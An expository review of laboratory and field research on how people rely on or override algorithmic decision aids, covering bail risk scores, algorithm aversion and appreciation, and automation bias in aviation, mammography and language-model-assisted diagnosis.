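# Human judgement with algorithmic decision aids: laboratory and field evidence

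## Decision aids and the two ways of studying their use

A decision aid is software that gives a score, forecast, alert or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Judges use such aids when they set bail, doctors when they read scans, and welfare caseworkers when they choose which families to visit. An aid makes a difference only when it changes what someone decides. Reliance is how far a person's decision moves towards the aid's output, and an override is a final decision that departs from the aid's recommendation. Researchers study both in two ways. In laboratory experiments, they give volunteers advice from an algorithm under controlled conditions. In field studies, they examine decisions made in courts, hospitals, agencies and firms where people already work with aids. The findings sometimes conflict, and interpreting a conflict requires knowing what each kind of study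 can measure.

### What the person sees

The simplest aid is a score, such as a number from 1 to 6 for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date. A category is coarser. It can be low, medium or high, or a flag that is either present or absent. An explicit recommendation, such as "cash bail", specifies an action, which scores and categories do not. A default also specifies an action, and it takes effect unless the person changes it. An alert appears only when a case crosses some threshold, as when a prescribing system warns a doctor that two drugs interact. In most cases the doctor sees no alert and has to judge how reassuring that is.

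The newest form of decision aid is text from a language model, software that writes prose in reply to a request. The text may be a summary of a file or an argued diagnosis. Reliance on it is hard to measure. When the advice is a numerical forecast, researchers can compute the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. They cannot compute this when a reader adopts one sentence of a paragraph and ignores the next.

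### Why a person still decides

Early studies gave reason to doubt, on accuracy alone, that decisions should be left to people. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors favoured success on parole for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees. Three prison psychiatrists who also gave their opinions were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) begins its history of the subject with this study. When the psychologist Paul Meehl published his review of the evidence in 1954, there were about 20 such comparisons. The statistical method equalled or beat the expert in every one, counting a later correction that changed the clinicians' only win to a tie.

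Grove and Meehl then reported on 136 studies, counting a difference in accuracy as decisive if it was roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The formula was decisively more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, while the other 64 were about even. In most of the studies the experts had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had data that the experts lacked. The 8 studies that favoured the experts had no field or profession in common. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of that analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

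All of this compares a person working alone with a formula working alone. Clinicians have long replied that they use both. Grove and Meehl rejected this reply, arguing that once the facts about a patient or a prisoner have been collected, somebody has to combine them, either by rule or in their head. A decision aid is more or less the compromise they objected to, since the formula combines some of the facts and a person then combines the result with everything else.

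The reasons for accepting that compromise are largely legal and political. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, point out that handing bail decisions entirely to an algorithm would be illegal in the United States, where federal law gives a detained person the right to have a court review the detention. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, cites Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which limits algorithmic decisions on important aspects of a person's life. Others want somebody to be accountable. Some also hope that the person will catch what the formula misses, but according to Meyer, studies fairly consistently find that a person with an aid does no better than the person or the aid alone, whichever is better.

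### One risk score, from the clerk to the judge

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk score that many American courts use when a judge decides whether, and on what terms, to release an arrested person before trial. It estimates the chances of a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA. *About the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the tool is based on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. Its publisher, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), supplies courts with guides and training for the PSA.

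A member of staff first looks up the arrested person's record and fills in nine factors, including age, pending charges, past convictions and past failures to appear. The factors do not include race or gender. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the factors used for each of the three estimates; a pending charge counts towards all of them.

APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) has pages of questions that call for judgement when staff fill in the factors. Suppose the jail's system lists a man's age as 21, while his criminal history lists it as 31 and contains ten years of adult arrests. Staff should then enter 31. If they cannot establish whether a conviction in another state was for a violent offence, they leave it out of the count of violent convictions. Someone who misses two cases listed for the same hour before the same judge has two failures to appear. Staff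 may use only official records, so a person who says he missed court because he was in hospital still has a failure to appear counted in his score, though staff may mention the hospital to the judge.

The next step involves no discretion. Each factor carries points based on how strongly it relates to the outcome (Laura and John Arnold Foundation, *Public Safety Assessment*, 2016). Software such as the *PSA Scoring App* converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6 and, for some people, a flag for violence.

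To turn these scores into recommendations, local officials have to draw up a table that matches scores to terms of release. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* advises them to fill each box with the terms they would want for a typical person with those scores, and to keep exceptions few. Some exceptions are hard to avoid, because a person with no record who faces a charge of first-degree violence will score very low. Two judges can get different recommendations for identical scores if their local tables differ. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the table recommended either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return to court, while APPR's own sample tables contain no cash bail.

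At the hearing, the judge has the printout, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and whatever the lawyers add about the defendant's job, family and years in the area. The judge may follow the recommendation, modify it or ignore it. The Associated Press (2019) reported on one hearing in Dane County. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one from a physical fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. The court commissioner, Brian Asmus, called it "a close call", said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", and ordered a signature bond.

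Officials seldom describe their own reliance so openly. Even so, nobody can tell from the remark what Asmus would have ordered without the printout.

### The kinds of study

Researchers have six main ways of getting at that question, or at some part of it.

| Study type | Who decides | What is at stake | What the researcher randomises | What the researcher measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
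| Laboratory experiment | Volunteers, usually laypeople | A small payment or nothing | The advice, its label or its quality | Answers and their accuracy | Whether professionals do the same at work |
| Vignette study | Often professionals | Nothing for the people in the cases | Whether a written or recorded case comes with the aid's output | Stated decisions | Behaviour under real consequences |
| Field experiment | Professionals at work | Liberty, health, money | Which cases get the aid, or who may override it | Real decisions and later outcomes | Whether another place would give the same result |
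| Natural experiment | Professionals at work | The same | Nothing; a rule change, cut-off or accident divides the cases | Real decisions and later outcomes | Effects on cases that the rule or accident did not touch |
| Analysis of override records | Professionals at work | The same | Nothing | How often, and where, decisions depart from the aid | What people would have decided without it |
| Ethnography | Professionals under observation | The same | Nothing | Routines, reasons, workarounds | The size of the aid's effect |

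Grgić-Hlača and colleagues ran a study that falls between the first two rows. They gave laypeople recruited online short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants then saw a computer program's prediction, learned that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and answered again. The advice had a small effect. Paying participants to follow the advice made them follow it more, but paying them for correct answers or telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not.

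The researchers considered using real judges but decided against it because judges differ in their experience of such tools and in their attitudes to jail. This is not a strong objection, because choosing at random which judges see the advice spreads those differences across both groups, though perhaps unevenly if there are only a few judges. The better argument for using laypeople is probably that they are easier to recruit in large numbers.

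The great advantage of a laboratory is that the researcher can know the right answer. But Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers may call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out the best one. In their example, a person chooses whether to book a flight that may be late. Booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late; not booking loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. If *p* is the chance of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 36%, so booking at 40% is a mistake. Researchers can fault participants for it only if they knew the payoffs and had some way to learn how often such flights run late. Of 39 studies that claimed to find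 flaws in people's judgement in AI-assisted decisions, 10 met this condition in at least one of their treatments. The problem is worse in the field, where a judge has no table of payoffs and what counts as an error depends on how one weighs a missed court date against a needless stay in jail.

Who makes the final decision also matters. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020) reviewed 118 experiments on people and automated systems and found that people seemed willing to rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but averse to giving up the decision altogether. Experiments in which people hand over the decision are therefore poor evidence about decision aids, which leave the decision to the person.

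Natural experiments depend on a useful feature that the setting happens to have, such as a score at which the recommendation changes from release to bail. People just below and just above that score are nearly alike, so a jump in decisions there is probably due to the recommendation. Researchers also use the staggered introduction of an aid across courts, or the near-random allocation of cases to strict and lenient officials.

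Ethnographers watch and interview people at work, often for months, and can notice things that no database records. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research by Christin on courts and newsrooms, which found that practitioners often had strategies to minimize an algorithm's influence on their work. If staff adjusted the inputs until the recommendation suited them, for example, a table of overrides would not show it.

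### Random assignment, and where the study takes place

In random assignment, chance determines which cases get the aid. The cases with and without it are then alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so a difference in decisions beyond what chance would produce must come from the aid. A study that supports such a causal conclusion about its own cases has internal validity. It has external validity if the result also holds for other people, places and stakes.

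*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in a working court in Dane County. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff scored every case, but gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number was even. The prosecutors who filed charges could not see the next number, so they could not steer a case into either group.

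*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports counts from the trial's interim data. In the 948 cases with a printout, the judge's choice between cash bail and a signature bond matched the recommendation 716 times (75.5%). In the 943 cases without a printout, the judge's choice matched the unseen recommendation 659 times (69.9%). The aid therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement would have occurred anyway, so a study of only the printout cases would have overstated the judge's reliance on the aid. The number of people who got a signature bond was the same in both groups, at 705, so the aid's small effect was on which people got one.

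It is harder to establish whether those decisions were better, partly because the outcome is visible only for some of them, a problem known as selective labels. For example, a court can record misconduct only by people it has released.

The trial has good internal validity, but its external validity is more limited than one might expect of a trial in a real court. Wisconsin has no bail bondsmen, so defendants must deposit cash bail with the court, and judges elsewhere may weigh a recommendation of bail differently. A judge who gets a printout in every second case, as in the trial, may also treat it differently from one who gets it in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) studies this kind of problem by applying a model of judges' behaviour to the Dane County data and simulating how an experiment's design alters the effect it measures.

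Whether a study takes place in the laboratory or the field is therefore separate from whether it is randomised. The setting mainly affects external validity, and the method of assignment mainly affects internal validity. All four combinations exist. Dane County's trial was a randomised field study. It ended after two and a half years, when Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. Later records cover the same court and tool but have no comparison group. A researcher could compare decisions before and after that date, but Covid-19 disrupted the courts a few months later, which would complicate the comparison.

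Laboratory studies can also lack a comparison group. If every participant answers, sees the advice and answers again, some may change their minds just because they took a second look. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the second look, the researcher needs to randomly assign some participants to answer twice without advice. Even with randomisation, a laboratory differs from a workplace. Advice on a participant's screen is hard to miss, but in a review of clinical studies cited by Meyer, practitioners didn't use decision support most of the times it was available.

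Laboratory experiments and override records differ in both setting and study design, so a gap between their results cannot simply be attributed to the setting. Comparing randomised experiments in the laboratory with randomised experiments at work better isolates the effect of setting. Such workplace experiments are scarce. In 2020, Imai and colleagues knew of no earlier real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

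## How people weigh a recommendation against their own judgement

A person who gets a recommendation can adopt it, ignore it or settle somewhere in between. Psychologists have studied that choice mainly through short experiments on volunteers, and two prominent sets of results seem to contradict each other. Some experiments show algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement to an algorithm that performs better. Others show algorithm appreciation, in which people give the same advice more weight when they believe an algorithm produced it. Part of the conflict arises because researchers asked participants different questions.

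### The standard advice experiment

In the usual design, a participant estimates some quantity, sees a piece of advice and then gives a final estimate. Researchers summarise the result as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first estimates 60, sees advice of 80 and settles on 65. She has moved 5 of the 20 units towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 5/20 = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it.

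The weight given to advice can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If someone first estimates 60 and is advised 80, moving to 85 gives a weight of 1.25, and moving to 55 gives −0.25. Researchers often reset such values to 1 and 0. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are very close, a trivial change can produce a large weight. For example, someone who starts at 78, sees 80 and moves to 79 has a weight of 0.5.

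How much weight a participant should give advice depends on how accurate the participant and the adviser are. Suppose their errors are independent and unbiased, each with a variance of 1. A final estimate that gives the advice weight *w* then has an error variance of (1 − *w*)² + *w*², which is lowest, at 0.5, when *w* is 0.5, so the participant should average the two numbers. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, cite earlier research in which people moved only 30–35% of the way towards the advice. At a weight of 0.3 the variance is 0.58, so people still get most of the benefit of the advice.

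Underweighting advice loses more accuracy when the adviser is better than the person. If an aid's typical error is half the person's, the best weight on its advice is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If their errors also have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, and the person's own estimate adds no accuracy. A weight of 0.3 would then lose much of the accuracy the aid could provide. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists, like volunteers, underweighted AI predictions.

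People rarely record a first estimate at work, so a field trial such as Dane County's measures how often decisions change rather than the weight of advice. A weight of 0.3 does not imply that a printout will change 30% of decisions, because a judge may move a long way towards the aid's estimate of risk and still make the same choice between cash bail and a signature bond.

### Aversion after seeing errors

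Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people had to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, rather than measuring the weight of advice. In the first experiment, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of a series of real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank among classmates. The model used the same facts.

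The experiment randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made forecasts for 15 students and learned the true result each time. A second saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, along with the true results. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and a control group skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

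The model was the better choice for all four groups, because its forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Confidence in the model, on a 5-point scale, averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

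The model's superiority was much clearer in a task about air travel. Online participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their average error was more than 8 ranks, compared with about 4 for the model. As before, watching the model made people less likely to choose it, both in a study with 410 participants and in a replication with 1,036. The researchers ran the replication because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

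Across the five experiments, 741 participants saw both the model's and the human's forecasts, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Among these 610, Dietvorst and colleagues still found a clear drop in choosing the model in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. In the fourth, the smaller airline study, the drop could have been chance.

In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Of these, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform, and a majority (55%) chose it even if they had seen its errors.

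Inflated expectations may explain some of the lost confidence. The control group in that study expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it placed only 6. People who had watched the model expected about 15. Participants also overestimated themselves, expecting to place about 17 states when the true figure was 2, and this estimate also fell by roughly half among people who had practised. On this measure, people lowered their expectations of the model and of themselves by about the same proportion, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they judge an algorithm's errors more severely than their own.

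The 2015 experiments made participants choose between relying on the algorithm entirely and not using it at all. *Overcoming algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which some participants could modify the algorithm's forecasts. These participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm, and they forecast better as a result. The preference held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes they could make. This agrees with the review by Chugunova and Sele. The 2015 results are therefore weak evidence of how a caseworker will treat a score she is free to override.

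### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues gave people the same advice but described its source differently. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could honestly attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed people's guesses. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

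People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to other people's in tasks where one might expect them to distrust a calculation. When participants forecast the chart positions of pop songs, they gave the algorithm a weight of 0.37 and other people 0.21. When they predicted how attractive and funny one stranger would find another, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the result of this matchmaking experiment. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give human advice more weight.

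The participants in these experiments never learned how well the algorithm had done. Neither did the control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues, which either preferred the model or were indifferent. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, because people may be willing to take an algorithm's advice at first and become less willing after watching it err. Footnotes and summaries elsewhere often leave this distinction unclear, and Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

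Findings also conflict because studies give people different alternatives to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, gave them no practice and asked whose estimate should determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, so the 22-point gap reflects people's attachment to their own judgement. A doctor with a decision aid also chooses between the algorithm and her own judgement, so experiments that compare an algorithm with a stranger probably overstate how readily she will defer.

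People can also prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it far too little weight. In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The most accurate weights would have been nearly 1 for the algorithm and about 0.5 for the person, so participants fell short by 0.66 and 0.26 respectively. Whether this counts as appreciation or aversion depends on whether one compares the algorithm's weight with the person's or with the most accurate weight.

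The label on the advice had less effect on experienced professionals. Logg and colleagues gave four questions to 301 online participants and 70 professionals working in American national security. One repeated the photograph question, and another asked how likely Britain was to begin its formal exit from the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, below the average weight of 0.30 typical of such research. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

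The claim about accuracy rests on only three forecasts. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that then happened, so ignoring it was not a mistake in hindsight. The professionals also differed from the online sample in more than expertise, since they were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men. The finding that they took less advice is more secure, but they also took less advice from humans, so it is not evidence that they especially distrust algorithms. It still suggests that results from laypeople may be a poor guide to what happens in courts and agencies.

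### Perceived ability and the wish for individual treatment

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Lu, Qin and colleagues, combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The researchers propose that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the decision to take account of someone as a unique individual. If either condition isn't met, people should favour humans.

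The results support this division. Where both conditions held, the average effect was *d* = 0.27 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Elsewhere it was *d* = −0.50 (95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. If responses in each group follow a bell curve, the higher average is above about 69% of the other group when the difference is 0.50, and about 61% when it is 0.27.

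MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), a summary of the research, gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI system for diagnosing skin cancer because they feel that their case needs individual understanding. A dermatologist who uses the system may care far less about whether it treats her as an individual, since she is not the one being diagnosed. The wish for individual understanding therefore probably matters more for public acceptance of a system than for a professional's reliance on it.

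"Aversion" also has a broader meaning in the meta-analysis than in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues. It includes cases where people prefer humans because they think, sometimes correctly, that AI is less capable. The average effects can't be read as measures of reliance either, because they combine what people said with what they did. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, so people who say they trust an algorithm may not adjust their judgement much towards its advice.

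The first condition, perceived ability, seems to matter to professionals. *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* combines two randomised experiments with a field study and interviews about AI advice on investments in financial technology. The experts believed that AI could use explicit knowledge well, but were less confident in its use of tacit knowledge, which people find hard to spell out. Their willingness to accept its advice depended on what the advice was, and a single average weight for "the algorithm" would conceal this variation.

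### Insulin doses and repeated choices

*Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper by Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), uses 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by people with diabetes to test Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation for aversion, that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves. Patients choose doses repeatedly, and their blood sugar soon gives them some idea of whether a dose was right. If the explanation is correct, they should cut their use of the algorithm sharply after it errs and increase it only a little after they err themselves.

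The patients increased their use of the algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes. If the two kinds of mistake were equally common, feedback would on balance have increased their use of the algorithm.

The mistakes were not randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. A patient may use the algorithm on ordinary days and set the dose herself after an unusual meal, when any dose is more likely to be wrong. Her own mistakes would then come from harder cases, and she might go back to the algorithm afterwards only because her meals were ordinary again. Patients who disliked the algorithm from the start may also have rarely used it, so the data would include few of their decisions in which it could err.

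Lin and colleagues ran a controlled laboratory experiment to find out why their result differed from the earlier one. People's reactions to errors favoured humans when they made a one-off choice, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, but favoured the algorithm when they chose repeatedly, as in the insulin records. The 2015 participants had watched 10 or 15 rounds of forecasts, but they chose only once, and that choice applied to all later forecasts.

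The difference in setting does not explain this conflict between laboratory and field results, because the field pattern also appeared in a laboratory once the researchers let people choose repeatedly instead of once. It is less clear why repetition has this effect. Perhaps people who can switch back next time have little reason to abandon an algorithm over one bad result, while those who must commit for good treat every error as a warning.

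Most workplace decision aids involve repeated choices, so in that respect the insulin study is the better guide, but it is a poor guide to jobs where feedback is slow or missing. A judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether that person would have come back to court, so she has few chances to notice her mistakes. People's skills and habits also change over months of use, apart from any reaction to the latest error.

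### What the participants could have known

Words such as "aversion" and "underweighting" imply that people are making a mistake. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers often make this claim without grounds. They assessed 39 studies from a sample of 46 published at computing and computational-linguistics conferences between 2018 and 2021. Ten gave participants enough information to support such a claim, though three of these did so in only some conditions. Another 25 did not give enough, and the remaining four reported too little detail to tell.

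In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers also scored answers by a different rule from the one used to pay participants, so someone who aimed for the bonus could appear to be making mistakes. Hullman and colleagues generally recommend using one rule for both. When participants know that rule and the odds, perhaps from past cases that show the predictions and the results, researchers can investigate why a participant decided poorly. The participant may have started with a mistaken idea of how common the outcome was, misread the display, revised her beliefs too little, or understood the odds and still picked the wrong action. Each fault would call for a different remedy, and a finding of "over-reliance" alone does not distinguish between them.

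Meeting this standard makes an experiment less like most jobs. That seems worth accepting when the aim is to show that people err, but the standard is unnecessary when the aim is only to show that a label or an experience changes what people do. Nobody told the participants who guessed a man's weight how accurate the advice was, so neither 0.45 nor 0.30 was a mistake given what they knew, but the label still had an effect.

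Hullman and colleagues applied their test to a sample of conference papers, but it can also be applied to the aversion and appreciation experiments, which were published in psychology journals. In the business-school task, the control group had seen no forecasts, so it is hard to fault them for choosing their own. Even participants who saw both sets of forecasts had little evidence about which would earn them more money. The bonuses reported by Dietvorst and colleagues imply that about 18% of the model's forecasts fell within 5 percentiles of the truth, compared with 14% of the participants' own. Over 15 practice rounds, that is fewer than three successes for the model and about two for the participant, and participants learned only afterwards that such successes would determine their pay. The airline task provides much stronger evidence of a mistake, because participants knew the payment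 rule before they practised, and those who saw both sets of forecasts typically saw their own miss by about twice as much as the model's.

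## How people catch or miss an aid's errors

An average weight of advice does not measure whether people move less towards the aid's output when it is wrong. It is usually called automation bias when people follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem the aid did not flag, because they relied on the aid instead of checking for themselves. Following a wrong recommendation is an error of commission, as when a doctor withdraws a safe drug because of a mistaken alert. Missing an unflagged problem is an error of omission, as when no alert appears and a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact dangerously.

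The "because" in the definition is hard to establish, since people also make mistakes without an aid and several prominent experiments have no unaided decisions for comparison.

### Simulated cockpits

Aviation researchers were the first to describe automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments outperformed those with the computer.

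*Automation*, a NASA report on the student experiments, compares performance on identical events with and without the aid. Students with the aid did modestly better when it worked properly, but missed more events when it failed to report a problem. Because both groups faced the same events, general inattention cannot explain the extra misses. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails.

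Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios that allowed for each. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, though those who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Pilots explaining their decisions also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, which is a reason for caution about any study that relies on people's own accounts of how they checked an aid.

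Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person cockpit crews were as likely as people working alone to miss what the automation failed to report (errors of omission) and to follow its wrong directions (errors of commission). Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, perhaps because trained people can check a recommendation but have no reason to start checking when an alert is missing.

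### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

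Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the aid's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the aid when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

These very large gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, rather than with no suggestion. The true split between harm and benefit can't be calculated from this experiment, but if an inexperienced reader would have got 60% right alone, about 40 points of the 60-point gap would be harm from wrong suggestions and the other 20 would be benefit from right ones.

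In a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers read 20 cases with and without AI. Of the cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable on their own but only 23% with the AI. The most experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both with and without it. The aid therefore caused errors of commission among the inexperienced readers, though each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

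The clearest evidence on errors of omission comes from an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on those images, 0.44 a second with the tool compared with 0.47 without it. Because this drop is so small, the readers may have been dismissing things they saw as well as searching less.

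On healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39% with the tool, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. One published example suggests why. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on a normal mammogram when they read it without the tool. Only two did so when the tool placed three prompts on it, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers may have found a score of 35 reassuring, although the researchers counted the prompts as false alarms.

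### Faulty advice from language models

Unlike a BI-RADS category, which is only a number, a language model's answer comes with reasons. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

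Physicians offered faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered unaltered ones scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores on the faulty cases by about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average also includes physicians who never saw the errors.

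This trial also had no group without AI. It shows that even trained physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not that they would have done better with no advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, made that comparison without planting any errors. They had 46 physicians working in dermatology answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answer to each question, with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

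The reported counts imply that the model was wrong in about one decision in eight. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%). Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

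The researchers did not randomise how convincing the citations were, so the apparent harm from citations may have other causes. Physicians who were already inclined to accept the model's answer might have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the sources separately from the answer. Questions with misleading sources may also have been harder, leaving physicians less sure to begin with. When the model was right, physicians corrected their own mistakes in 77% of cases if they thought the sources supported its answer, compared with 34% if they saw no support.

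### Too much reliance and too little

Experiments on automation bias suggest that people rely on aids too much, while the previous section described people who moved too little towards advice. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) adds to the evidence that people rely on aids too little. In its experiment, 127 people performed a signal detection task, deciding whether a signal was present in unclear evidence, with and without a diagnostic aid. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty between participants, and compared their accuracy with that of the best possible strategy. People always fell short of that strategy, and did so by the most when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when they had most to gain from relying on the aid.

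A simple example shows how both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose she is right in 70% of yes-or-no cases, the aid is right in 90%, and their errors are independent. In 27% of cases the aid is right and she is wrong, and in 7% she is right and the aid is wrong. If she cannot tell these apart and gives way in 60% of all disagreements, her accuracy is

0.63 + 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.82

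where 0.63 is the share of cases in which both are right. She would have reached 0.90 by always following the aid, so she relies on it too little. Yet whenever the aid is wrong and she is right, she gives up her correct answer 60% of the time. A researcher who looked only at those cases would conclude that she relies on it too much.

She cannot tell good advice from bad, so a warning to be more sceptical would save some of her correct answers but make her miss a larger number of corrections. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues could tell the difference to some extent. They switched to the model's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but abandoned their own correct answers in only 35% of the cases where it was wrong.

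### Rare conditions and planted errors

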